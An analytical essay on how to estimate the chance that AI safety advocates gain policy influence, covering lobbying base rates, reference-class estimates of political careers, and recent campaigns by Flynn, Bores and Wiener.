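# Estimating the chance that AI safety advocates gain policy influence, and the biases in such estimates

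## What counts as policy influence, and who estimates the chance of it?

A person or group has policy influence if, without them, an official would have acted differently or the resulting policy would have been different. Political scientists have looked for such influence among farm lobbies, industry associations and non-governmental organisations. People who want governments to act on the risks of advanced AI now ask whether their own work has any. Here, an advocate is anyone, paid or unpaid, who tries to get policymakers to adopt a position or measure. A policymaker is an elected member, minister, civil servant or one of their senior staff who makes, drafts or enforces policy. In a legislature, advocates often meet only a staffer, who works for a member's office or a committee, and not the member.

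Several practical decisions depend on the chance of success. Someone with a political background may be deciding whether to move to Washington or Brussels. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends the work only to people whose personal fit is especially good, and suggests that newcomers first spend a year in a job such as legislative staffing. A funder has to choose between an advocacy group and a research institute, and a researcher between another paper and a month of meetings. Volunteers face the same question with smaller stakes. *Talking to Congress* drew on ten discussions with current and former congressional staff, and about 50 hours of research, to help organisers and private citizens decide whether contacting Congress is worth their time.

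### From contact to enforcement

Influence comes at the end of a series of steps. An advocate contacts an official's office, usually by email. Some offices reply, and some replies lead to a meeting. The official may come to believe that the risk is serious, and may then say so in public. Enough public support from the right people can help a measure pass, but the measure changes what companies do only if some authority enforces it. The volunteers in *Our current big stupid* describe the early steps as getting a reply, continuing to answer until there is a meeting, staying in touch, sending more information, and suggesting particular motions, debates and votes.

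"A 30% chance of success" means something different at each link.

| Link | What 30% would mean |
|---|---|
| Contact to meeting | Of 100 offices that receive an email, about 30 grant a meeting |
| Meeting to belief | Of 100 officials who take a meeting, about 30 come to think the risk serious, though outsiders cannot see which |
| Belief to public position | Of 100 officials who think so, about 30 sign a statement or give a speech |
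| Public position to adopted measure | One particular bill has a 30% chance of becoming law within a stated time |
| Adopted measure to enforcement | Once the law is in force, there is a 30% chance that a regulator penalises a company that breaks it |

Emails, meetings and statements each involve a single official, so an advocate can try a hundred times and count the results. A law is one event for a whole government. An advocate can fail with most officials and still see a bill pass, if the few who listened control its progress. An advocate can also win the sympathy of many officials without any law being passed.

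The time allowed for a forecast matters as well. In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, which would have required safety testing before release and assigned liability for certain harms. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months after its introduction. Wiener later introduced SB-53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiener's team had narrowed the bill to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. A forecast in early 2024 that California would probably pass an AI safety law would have looked wrong at the end of that year and right a year later, though it would still have been wrong if "safety law" meant one that required testing.

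The middle of the chain, between a meeting and a public position, needs finer divisions. Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, sets out four levels of engagement for a single policymaker:

- Level 0, aware: knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1, convinced: accepts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future.
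- Level 2, engaged: actively pushes for measures against that risk.
- Level 3, champion: pushes for them even at some cost, or alone.

Segerie discloses that he runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of work. He calls this "either a conflict of interest or two years of data" and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. His view of international forums comes from his own meetings, and he guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he met had not reached Level 0. For the US Congress, he cites a public count of 40 sitting members, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task). He places those statements at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three champions. Two people assessing the same Congress could therefore differ more than tenfold on how many members advocates have won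 over, depending on which level they require.

He also gives the forty a doubling time of about five and a half months, which does not fit the rest of his account. He puts the number in early 2023 at "a handful", and five members doubling at that pace would have become several hundred by mid-2026. The doubling time can therefore apply only to some shorter period.

One reader of the post thought the levels were too uneven to measure and proposed eight instead, with separate levels for private and public concern and a top level for politicians who persuade other politicians. Segerie agreed. Separating private from public concern is useful because an official risks little by agreeing politely in a closed meeting, and the agreement leaves no evidence that anyone else can check.

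Enforcement is a separate obstacle. Segerie thinks it entirely plausible that the European Union's AI Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even where companies plainly fail to comply, citing how little the EU has enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies. In *The question of interest group influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2008) define influence as control over political outcomes, which can mean either the authorities' official position or its actual implementation. They also observe that many scholars of European interest groups had studied what gives groups access to decision-makers, not how much influence they have. Advocates face the same temptation to measure access instead of influence, because meetings are easy to count.

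### The terms that estimates rely on

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable past cases. If legislators introduced 200 bills on some subject and 10 became law, the base rate would be 5%. A forecaster with no other information about the next bill would start by giving it a 5% chance of becoming law.

The set of cases that the forecaster picks is the *reference class*, and the choice is rarely obvious. SB-53 could be classed as a California bill, a bill that large technology companies opposed, a second attempt after a veto, or a bill that followed recommendations from a panel the governor had set up. Each description fits a different set of past bills, probably with a different success rate. A narrower class resembles the current case more closely but contains fewer examples, sometimes none.

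A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose one in five officials who are emailed grants a meeting, and 30% of those who take a meeting later support the advocate in public. The chance of public support is then 30% given a meeting, but 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, given that an email was sent. Published success rates often start from the meeting. For example, ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all tasks). *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112, but these numbers leave out the lawmakers who ignored its emails.

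*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of fifty bills a 30% chance of passing is well calibrated if about fifteen pass. The outcome of one bill is almost no evidence of calibration, because a 30% forecast is compatible with either result. Advocates who work on a single campaign for years may never see enough outcomes to learn whether their estimates are well calibrated.

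A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the cases someone observes are not typical of all cases. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives an example from research on lobbying. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, keeps a database of the proposals it has sent to the Council and Parliament. A researcher who samples from that database will miss every idea that lobbyists blocked before the Commission proposed it, and so will underestimate lobbyists' influence.

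### How political scientists measure influence

Even a perfect forecast of whether a bill will pass would not settle how much an advocate matters. In symbols, the advocate's influence on a measure is

P(adopted | the advocate acts) − P(adopted | the advocate does not act).

If a bill has a 30% chance of passing with an advocate's help and would have a 25% chance without it, the advocate's influence is five percentage points. Researchers can observe only one of these situations, so they have to infer the other.

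Dür explains why influence is hard to infer. Groups work through several channels at once. They lobby officials, campaign in public, try to affect who gets elected or appointed, and, if they are businesses, may benefit from officials' fear of losing investment. Opposing groups can cancel each other out. A group that prevented something worse looks as if it lost when judged by the law's final text. A group that shaped a proposal early may have no reason to lobby later, so a researcher who watches only the final vote misses its influence. Dür reviews three methods, each with its own weakness.

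The simplest method is to survey groups about their own influence or one another's, or to ask expert observers. This is cheap and can cover all the channels of influence at once, but it measures perceived influence. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking an opposing lobby. In research on European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they were weak and business was powerful, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts have less at stake but tend to repeat received opinion, for instance that big companies are powerful. Most of what AI safety advocates publish about their own effect is also evidence of perceived influence.

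Another method compares outcomes with what each group wanted. Schneider and Baltz, whose studies Dür discusses, did this for 15 proposals by the European Commission in four countries. They located three points on a scale: the group's ideal policy, the initial position of the responsible ministry, and the country's final position. The group's influence was then

|ideal − initial| − |ideal − final|.

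A group whose ideal is 10, facing a ministry that moves from 4 to 7, scores 3 because the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3. The method can pick up the effects of secret lobbying, and it works across many cases. It can also give a group credit for luck, because public opinion or a stronger ally may have moved the ministry. Groups may overstate their demands as a bargaining tactic, which makes the recorded ideal point wrong. Simple tallies of wins can also mislead, because a group that wins on 20% of issues looks weak even if those are the only issues it cares about.

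The third method, the most common in EU research, is to trace how a decision came about, using interviews, documents and press reports. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. She relied on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing. A careful researcher can rule out rival explanations this way, but only for a few cases, and scholars tend to choose the most contentious ones. The record also has gaps, and a researcher who finds no trace of a private conversation may conclude that it had no effect. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of influence. One judged an oil companies' forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, even though it had fended off an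 EU compensation fund for oil pollution that it strongly opposed. Dür reasonably disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted.

Dür thinks that tracing probably underestimates influence, that comparing outcomes with preferences probably overestimates it, and that researchers should combine methods where they can. Surveys can err in either direction. He was writing about established groups in the EU, many of them businesses, so his examples are weak evidence of how much influence a small group of AI safety advocates has, but the problems of inference are largely the same.

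80,000 Hours, which took advice from people in the field, credits advocates with a crucial role in California's SB-53 and a similar law in New York. Comparing the outcome with what advocates wanted suggests less influence, because SB-53 lacked the testing and liability rules of SB-1047, which advocacy groups such as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project had helped get through the legislature. Tracing how the decision was made gives mixed evidence. Wiener based SB-53 on the recommendations of the governor's panel, which called for transparency and whistleblower protections. But much of the coalition from the SB-1047 fight carried over, and 80,000 Hours thinks this let SB-53 pass quickly. On this evidence, advocates probably had more effect on whether and when California got a law than on what was in it. That is still a judgement about what would have happened without them, and 80,000 Hours itself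 warns that several groups usually claim partial credit for the same result.

### The turn to outreach

For years few people in AI safety tried to influence policymakers directly. On the field's online forums, sceptics doubted that a small group could achieve anything big through policy. Defenders answered that governments, with their scale and their power to compel, were about the most powerful means of change available. Segerie recalls a 2022 post which proposed that more people work on buying time and fewer on technical research. The prevailing reply was that they would do outreach badly and that it would backfire. He thinks this was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, many also believed that anyone who raised human extinction with an official would look odd.

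In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath, one participant describes holding some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He says that when he asked others who worked on AI governance about their experience, the vast majority had never spoken to a staffer. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, had met more than 50 staffers and were drafting a model bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for technical research, turned its whole strategy towards communications. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours, AI safety leaders in a survey picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

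The usual evidence for that shortage is a head count. Segerie cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to each advocate in US AI governance, which comes from Green-Lowe's 2025 count of 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates. Green-Lowe worked from public staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, sorted people largely by job title, and put the true ratio between 3 and 4. He left out his own staff because he expected the Center to run out of money, and he did not publish the list of names. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy on the side, the ratio fell to a little under 3. The exact ratio is uncertain, but a great many people would have to be misclassified for advocates to outnumber researchers.

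Green-Lowe directed an advocacy group that had failed to win funding from most of the field's large donors, and he made the count to argue that money and staff should move from research to advocacy. Segerie uses it for the same purpose and would like at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. Anyone with a few hours could repeat the count, so their stake is no reason to reject it. Their inference from the count to the recommendation is weaker, because a shortage of advocates makes the next one valuable only if policymakers respond to advocacy, which a head count doesn't measure.

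## What do political careers suggest about the odds of reaching office?

An advocate who doubts that policymakers will listen can try to become one. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, began quantifying that option well before most of them thought about lobbying. They looked for people similar to the prospective politician who had tried, and counted how many succeeded. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, calls this reference class forecasting. Between 2012 and 2015 it published three estimates using this method, two for Britain and one for the United States. The estimates concern winning office and what a politician can do there, so they apply only indirectly to advocates who don't run. But 80,000 Hours published its arithmetic, so readers can see how much the result depends on who is counted.

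### From all Britons to 22 student presidents

Carl Shulman made the first estimate in 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* He started with a random resident's chance of being a member of Parliament (MP), which was 1 in 96,000 in mid-2010, when Britain had about 62.26 million people and 650 MPs. The chance of serving at some point in life is higher because MPs are replaced over time. A parliamentary study had found 906 living former members, and Shulman estimated that at least 3,100 living people, or about 1 in 20,000, were past, present or future MPs.

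Shulman then narrowed the group by education. In 2010, 102 MPs were Oxford graduates, and the university awards about 3,000 undergraduate degrees a year. He estimated that about six people from each year's graduates would eventually enter Parliament, or 1 in 500. Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE), a degree known for attracting future politicians, accounted for just under 8% of Oxford's degrees but more than a third of its MPs, which put a PPE graduate's chance at about 1 in 125. Leaving out foreign students, most of whom cannot stand for Parliament, raised it to about 1 in 108.

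Most PPE graduates never seek a seat, and Shulman did not want to count them as failures, so he looked for people who had shown that they wanted office. He chose 11 former presidents of Oxford's student union and 11 of the Oxford Union, a debating society, from 1974 onwards. Students compete hard for both posts. From Google searches, he concluded that ten of the 22 had pursued politics in some form and four had become MPs. Assuming that half of those he could not trace had sought office and failed, he put the chance of success at "perhaps 1 in 3" for someone of similar ability and connections who chooses to try.

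The estimates for prime minister are much more speculative. Shulman noted that Oxford's advantage seems to grow with seniority, since nine of the 13 prime ministers since 1940 had studied there. He guessed that a former student president who was already an MP might have as much as a 1 in 100 chance of becoming prime minister. Multiplying that by the 1 in 3 chance of becoming an MP gives 1 in 300, the upper end of his range of 1 in 500 to 1 in 300 for a president still at Oxford.

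### Who counts as having tried?

Shulman did not show how he calculated "1 in 3", but readers can reconstruct the calculation from his notes on each president. He counted two people from each list as untraceable. If half of those four tried and failed, 12 people tried in total and four succeeded.

The count of ten people who "pursued politics" is the weak point. One of them rose through the local civil service to run a London borough's administration, another worked as private secretary to Edward Heath, and a third inherited a seat in the House of Lords. The notes mention only six people running for the House of Commons, four of whom won. The same 22 careers therefore support very different success rates, depending on who counts as having pursued politics.

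| Who counts as having tried | Became MPs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the student presidents | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| Those who pursued politics, plus half of the untraceable | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Those who pursued politics | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Those with a known run for the Commons | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Even if 12 is the right number of attempts, it is a very small sample. With four successes in 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 10% to 65%.

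The 67% is probably the least useful figure for someone planning a career. A candidate for one of Britain's main parties must win selection by the party before facing the voters, and someone who spends years failing to win selection leaves little trace online. MPs typically enter Parliament between the ages of 35 and 50, some after several defeats, and people who gave up earlier can easily be mistaken for people who never wanted the job.

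The condition "if they tried" also tends to drop out when people repeat the figure. After 80,000 Hours presented the research in a talk at Oxford, the student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the headline "Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP". In Shulman's sample, two of the 11 Union presidents became MPs. *Cherwell* also reported a chance of 1 in 12 for PPE students who want a seat, while the president of the university's PPE society put the average student's chance at around 1 in 100. Those two numbers are compatible. If 1 in 108 PPE students becomes an MP, and only one in nine wants to, the rate among those who want to is 1 in 12.

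However, nobody had surveyed how many PPE students want to be MPs. Two years later Paul Christiano, also writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated from conversations with students that between a fifth and a third were committed to a political career. Applying his estimate improves the odds from 1 in 108 to between 1 in 22 and 1 in 36. Some of those students would have wanted behind-the-scenes jobs, so the odds for would-be MPs could be better still.

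### From the American public to congressional staff

80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) applied the same method to the United States. Congress has 535 seats and the country had 320 million people, so about 1 in 600,000 residents was a member. Among the members, 102 had once worked as congressional staffers, which made former staffers a promising group to examine. The calculation has four steps:

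1. Congress employs about 15,000 politically oriented staffers at a time. If they stay five years on average, there are roughly 100,000 current and former staffers aged 40 to 75, the ages at which people usually serve.
2. Since 102 of those 100,000 are in Congress, about 1 in 1,000 is a member now.
3. Members serve 12 years on average, so the membership turns over about three times during those 35 years. The chance that a staffer serves at some point is about 1 in 330.
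4. If 1 in 8 staffers hopes to win a seat, and nobody else ever does, the chance for those who hope to is about 1 in 40.

The author calls the 1 in 8 figure an "intuitive guess", and the estimated chance is inversely proportional to it. The chance is 1 in 110 if a third of staffers want to be members, and about 1 in 17 if only 1 in 20 do.

The same calculation for Harvard Law School starts with the 18 members of Congress among roughly 20,000 graduates of the right age, which implies a chance of about 1 in 375 of ever serving. Contacts at the school thought that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 students would seriously contemplate running, which raises the chance for those students to between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12. The author again assumes that every future member already had the ambition as a student. If a graduate with no political plans at 25 runs at 45 and wins, the calculation counts that win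 toward the students who did have plans and so overstates their odds.

Comparing 1 in 600,000 with 1 in 40 also overstates how much better the odds are for ambitious staffers, because the first figure is the chance of being in Congress today and the second is the chance of ever serving. With average service of 12 years and a lifespan of 80, about 3,600 living Americans would serve at some point in their lives, or roughly 1 in 90,000. The odds for ambitious staffers are still more than 2,000 times better than that.

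The 1 in 40 figure doesn't show how much becoming a staffer improves a person's chance of reaching Congress. 80,000 Hours says that staffers gain experience and contacts, but that people who win such competitive jobs were already unusual, and that its data cannot separate these effects. Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours made the same point about Oxford when he told Cherwell that the research showed correlation, not causality. Someone who already works in Congress can still use the figure as a rough starting point, but someone deciding whether to take the job cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that the job multiplies a person's chance by one and a half. Typical ambitious staffers who would have had a 1 in 60 chance without the job would then have a 1 in 40 chance, but a newcomer with little feel for politics who starts at 1 in 3,000, and takes the job because of the statistic, would have a 1 in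 2,000 chance.

The average may not describe many people in the group either. The author suspects that a few graduates of the top law schools have a very high chance of election and most have almost none. He or she expects those with a high chance to have charisma and political contacts, among other things. The article's final estimate for highly motivated people who could plausibly become staffers or enter a top law school therefore ranges from about 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 10 for the most politically skilled.

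### From winning office to influence

A seat is useful to an advocate only if it brings influence. Christiano tried to include that in 2014, in 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*. He asked how much government spending an able Oxford PPE graduate who aims at politics could expect to direct, averaged over the many who fail and the few who succeed:

£720 billion × 1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 = £150 million.

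The £720 billion is British public spending in 2013. Christiano estimated that PPE graduates had a sixth of the influence of MPs and ministers, because they made up about 5% of MPs and 20–25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. The 1/50 is one committed student's share of that influence within a year group of about 200 British students. He got the 1/8 by halving the influence of MPs and ministers on policy three times, to allow for voters, other players in party politics, and officials and regulators. The last factor reflects his view that policy determines only about half of how money is spent. He matched one year of spending with one year of students to avoid modelling how long a career lasts.

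He then divided the total by a factor of 2 to 20, because a politician with unusual goals must bargain for allies, and because much political influence works slowly through precedent and opinion, which makes it hard to direct at one project. The final range was £7.5 million to £75 million. For a politically motivated student from Oxford and Cambridge as a whole, it was only about £1 million to £10 million.

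Christiano warned that the error in his estimate was at least tenfold. He found no academic consensus on how much influence MPs and ministers have, so the 1/8 and the final adjustment are judgement calls. He also called his inputs conservative but expected further inquiry to lower the estimate. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a forecaster who expects to lower an estimate should already have done so.

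#### Correcting for an exceptional record

Christiano bases some of that caution on regression to the mean, the tendency of people or groups picked for extreme results to be less extreme when measured again. PPE stands out because its graduates hold so many high offices. Part of an exceptional record usually comes from luck or from the period, so he expected the degree's share of influence to be lower in other decades, and even lower if political jobs outside Parliament were included.

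He picked 15% as a middle value between 5% and 25%, without using a formula, and the calculation rounds this up to one sixth. But he would also have obtained 15% with no correction if MPs and ministers had equal influence. He thought ministers had more, so choosing the middle value does lower the estimate, though nobody can say by how much. He judged the whole problem "a modest consideration".

A standard correction takes a weighted average of a group's own success rate and the rate in a wider group:

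corrected rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × wider rate, with w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of cases in the group, and k is larger when similar groups differ less in their true success rates. A larger k moves the corrected rate further towards the wider rate.

Take Shulman's four MPs from 12 attempts, and use the 1 in 12 for ambitious PPE students as the wider rate. If k is 12, each rate gets half the weight:

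½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1/12 = 5/24, or about 21%.

The chance falls from 1 in 3 to roughly 1 in 5, or to 1 in 6 with k at 24. Both values of k are illustrative, because estimating k would require success rates for many student societies. The correction may be too large, because student presidents have already won a contested election and are probably better politicians than the average PPE student who wants a seat. Given the small sample, 1 in 5 or 1 in 6 is still a more sensible starting point than 1 in 3.

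### Flynn, Bores and Wiener

Three candidates with ties to effective altruism or AI safety have since run for Congress in prominent races. Carrick Flynn, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, entered the 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's sixth district. Donors from the effective altruism movement helped make his primary campaign one of the best-funded in US history. He received about half as many votes as the winner.

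Supporters had argued on the movement's online forum that Flynn could help pass the White House's $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics. They thought the plan could save so many lives that even a chance of success below 1% would justify the effort. His defeat does not refute a forecast that low. A critic on the same forum argued that Flynn could have done little even if he had won. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House that autumn, which they did, and a new Democrat would then have had little power. Flynn would also have arrived too late to shape much of that year's budget and would have had no say in the Senate, where the plan was most likely to stall. Of 101 new representatives in the most recent complete Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The critic concluded that the movement would do better to persuade existing politicians than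 to elect its own.

Alex Bores started with more political experience. As a member of New York's state assembly, he was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law, and in October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, soon began to campaign against him. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had given Bores "a nice boost". Just before the vote, WUWM also judged, in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that the heavy advertising had mainly raised his profile.

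Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported a result of 39% to 35% with most votes counted, while Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* gave Bores 34%. Transformer reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and that super PACs on the AI safety side spent more than $19 million for him, including over $13 million from a committee in the Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly.

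It is hard to tell how much either side's spending affected the result. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the election. That rise could reflect the backlash against the industry, the money spent in his favour, or his own campaigning. Much of the money supporting Bores arrived late, when, according to 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, campaigns find it harder to use well. Transformer concluded that AI "is not currently a winning issue" but that opposing the industry need not ruin a candidate. One primary with a well-connected favourite is weak evidence for either claim.

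Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB-1047 and SB-53, won the San Francisco House seat in November 2026, even though Nancy Pelosi, who had held it for nearly 40 years, endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). With about 57% of the vote counted, Wiener led 55% to 44% (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Chan conceded, though she expected the gap to narrow.

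Campaign filings show at least $18 million behind Scott Wiener and $5 million behind Connie Chan, from all sources (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). The AI industry's contribution included a reported $3 million from Public First Action, on top of earlier support (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But money did not decide everything in that race, since Saikat Chakrabarti spent $8.8 million in the June primary and failed to reach the final round. Lu (2026), in *$211 per vote*, calculated that Wiener spent about $61 for each vote he received.

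One win in three campaigns is consistent with almost any success rate, and the three candidates differ too much to make a good reference class. Wiener and Bores were state legislators, as about half of the members of Congress in 2015 had been, while Flynn was a researcher. Wiener was also well known for his work on housing and transgender rights, so his victory is only weak evidence that voters reward candidates for supporting AI safety.

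The importance of a win also depends on what the losing candidate would have done in office, and in Manhattan that difference may be smaller than the spending suggests. Lasher disavowed the AI companies' committees and promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, but Bores had much more detailed plans for AI, including mandatory independent safety tests, and would probably have spent more time on the subject.

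### The odds that 80,000 Hours gives now

In its current review of US electoral politics, 80,000 Hours tells readers that they could have "a decent chance of winning", particularly in elections for lower offices such as state legislatures. Later, when discussing the drawbacks of running, it says that "Most campaigns lose" and that even an unusually well-run campaign has a good chance of failing. Both statements can be true because the odds differ so much between offices, but a reader cannot turn them into a probability, and the review contains no figure like 1 in 40.

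The review cites six California state assembly candidates who faced no primary opponent in 2024 as evidence that many races are open to newcomers. These candidates may have been weak politicians whom nobody bothered to challenge, but they may also have been strong enough to deter challengers, in which case a newcomer would do badly. The success rate of first-time candidates for state legislative seats with no incumbent would be a better guide, and anyone with access to the election records could calculate it.

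## How often does lobbying change policy?

Most advocates try to persuade officeholders rather than run for office themselves. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on how often this works. It followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. After about four years, policy had not changed on 58 of them. The other 40 give a base rate of roughly 40% for policy change on an issue, but the chance for any one proposal is lower.

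### A random sample of lobbying

Journalists and scholars tend to study famous fights or bills that reach a vote, which leaves out most failures. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to include proposals that hardly anyone noticed except their backers. No list of those exists, so they started with the reports that lobbying organisations must file with Congress. The 1996 reports contained 49,518 mentions of issues by 5,907 organisations. They sampled organisations at random, weighting each by the number of issues it had listed. They then asked a lobbyist at each sampled organisation about the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on, even if the lobbyist wanted to discuss a more interesting one.

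A busy organisation was more likely to enter the sample, but each of its issues was less likely to be its most recent. These effects offset, so the 98 issues should be typical of what lobbyists worked on, with extra weight for issues that occupied many organisations. The issues ranged from normal trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs.

The researchers interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not those people worked together. They found 214 sides with 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom were government officials. Baumgartner's lecture slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008), list 130 sides that wanted change and 84 that defended existing policy.

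The researchers recorded the outcome of each issue at the end of the Congress in which they studied it, and again two years later. They called a change significant if it was likely to have a large effect on the people concerned. Supporters of change usually got most or all of what they wanted when the change was significant, but only part of it when the change was modest. For example, health professionals who wanted insurers to cover hearing tests for infants won 22 federal grants of about $150,000 each to states, which the researchers counted as a modest change.

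| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Many of these campaigns lasted much longer than the study. On 62 issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it. Some of the 58 unchanged policies have probably changed since, but Baumgartner and colleagues expected many of the challenges never to succeed. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have now returned to the same issues in a conference paper, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. In the abstract, they ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups, but they don't report an answer.

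### Why a challenger's chance is below 40%

The 40% is the share of issues on which policy changed, in any direction and for any reason. On 22 issues, rival sides wanted different changes. If exactly one challenging side won on each of the 40 issues where policy changed, 40 of the 130 challengers succeeded, or 31%. The same calculation gives 23% after two years, close to the 24% that the researchers' statistical model predicts for a typical challenger when the president's administration is not defending existing policy. When the administration does defend it, the prediction falls to 6%.

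These averages cover very different cases. Congress has to renew farm programmes every few years, so some kind of farm bill was likely to pass. A law to reduce needle injuries among hospital workers passed both chambers with no votes against it. An advocate whose proposal has organised opponents and no deadline should expect worse odds than these averages.

A policy change after lobbying also doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it, and the change may not last. Labour unions lobbied for years to get rules protecting workers from physical strain. The Clinton administration issued the rules after the November 2000 election, and the Republican Congress revoked them before they took effect. The unions could have counted the campaign as a success at the end of 2000 and as a failure soon afterwards.

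Defending a policy is much easier than changing one. In the model, a typical side defending existing policy has an 88% chance of keeping it for two years, but a 29% chance if the administration is pushing for change. If California policymaking works like federal policymaking, an advocate who wants to protect SB-53 from repeal therefore starts with much better odds than one who wants a new law.

### Why changes tend to be large

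Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant. That surprised political scientists who had learned from Charles Lindblom's 1959 work on "muddling through" that governments mostly adjust policy in small steps. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the pattern to legislators' limited attention. The few legislators who control the agenda have far more proposals than time, so they rarely think a small flaw in an existing policy is worth the effort. By the time they take up an issue, they have usually concluded that the policy is seriously wrong, so they have little reason to stop at a small correction.

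Officials also watch one another. Once enough of them expect a proposal to pass, others join to have a say in the details, and some opponents start to bargain. Support can therefore build quickly after years of stalemate. For example, the limit on sulphur in petrol changed little from year to year until the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90% at the end of the Clinton administration. A report had by then united environmentalists and car makers behind a lower limit.

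The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks from the count of 27 out of 40. The researchers judged significance partly by how much the supporters of change got, so the category mixes the size of a change with the success of a campaign. They also concede that Lindblom wrote mostly about government agencies, while their sample leans towards Congress.

A lack of progress is only moderate evidence of failure. Of the 68 issues on which nothing had happened after two years, ten (about 15%) saw significant change in the next two, and none saw modest change. An AI safety group that has spent two years in Washington without result could reasonably start from about a 15% chance of significant change in the next two years, then adjust for the particulars of its proposal.

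### What money explains

In the synopsis of their book, Baumgartner and colleagues state that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. Knowing only how much money each side had would therefore barely help someone predict the results. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so on 47%. Allies in government mattered more, and in Baumgartner's slides the side with more senior officials usually won.

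Money predicts so little partly because rich groups attract rich opponents and often have poor allies. One dispute was over whether manufacturers could make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. The drug industry's trade association, one of the best-funded lobbies in Washington, opposed the idea. ACT UP, a protest group that had no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff, supported it. But ACT UP had many allies and the drug companies had few, so the gap in resources was smaller between the two sides than between the two organisations. Congress dropped the measure, and President Clinton then adopted it by executive order.

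One side was far richer than its opponents on only 19 of the 98 issues. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where challengers had the advantage and one of the seven where defenders had it. In the researchers' model, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raises challengers' chance of some change within two years from 17% to 32%, but there is no significant benefit after four years. Money can therefore nearly double a challenger's short-term chance of changing policy and still explain very little of who wins, because most campaigns face opponents with similar resources. The 5% figure does not mean that an advocacy group's budget makes no difference.

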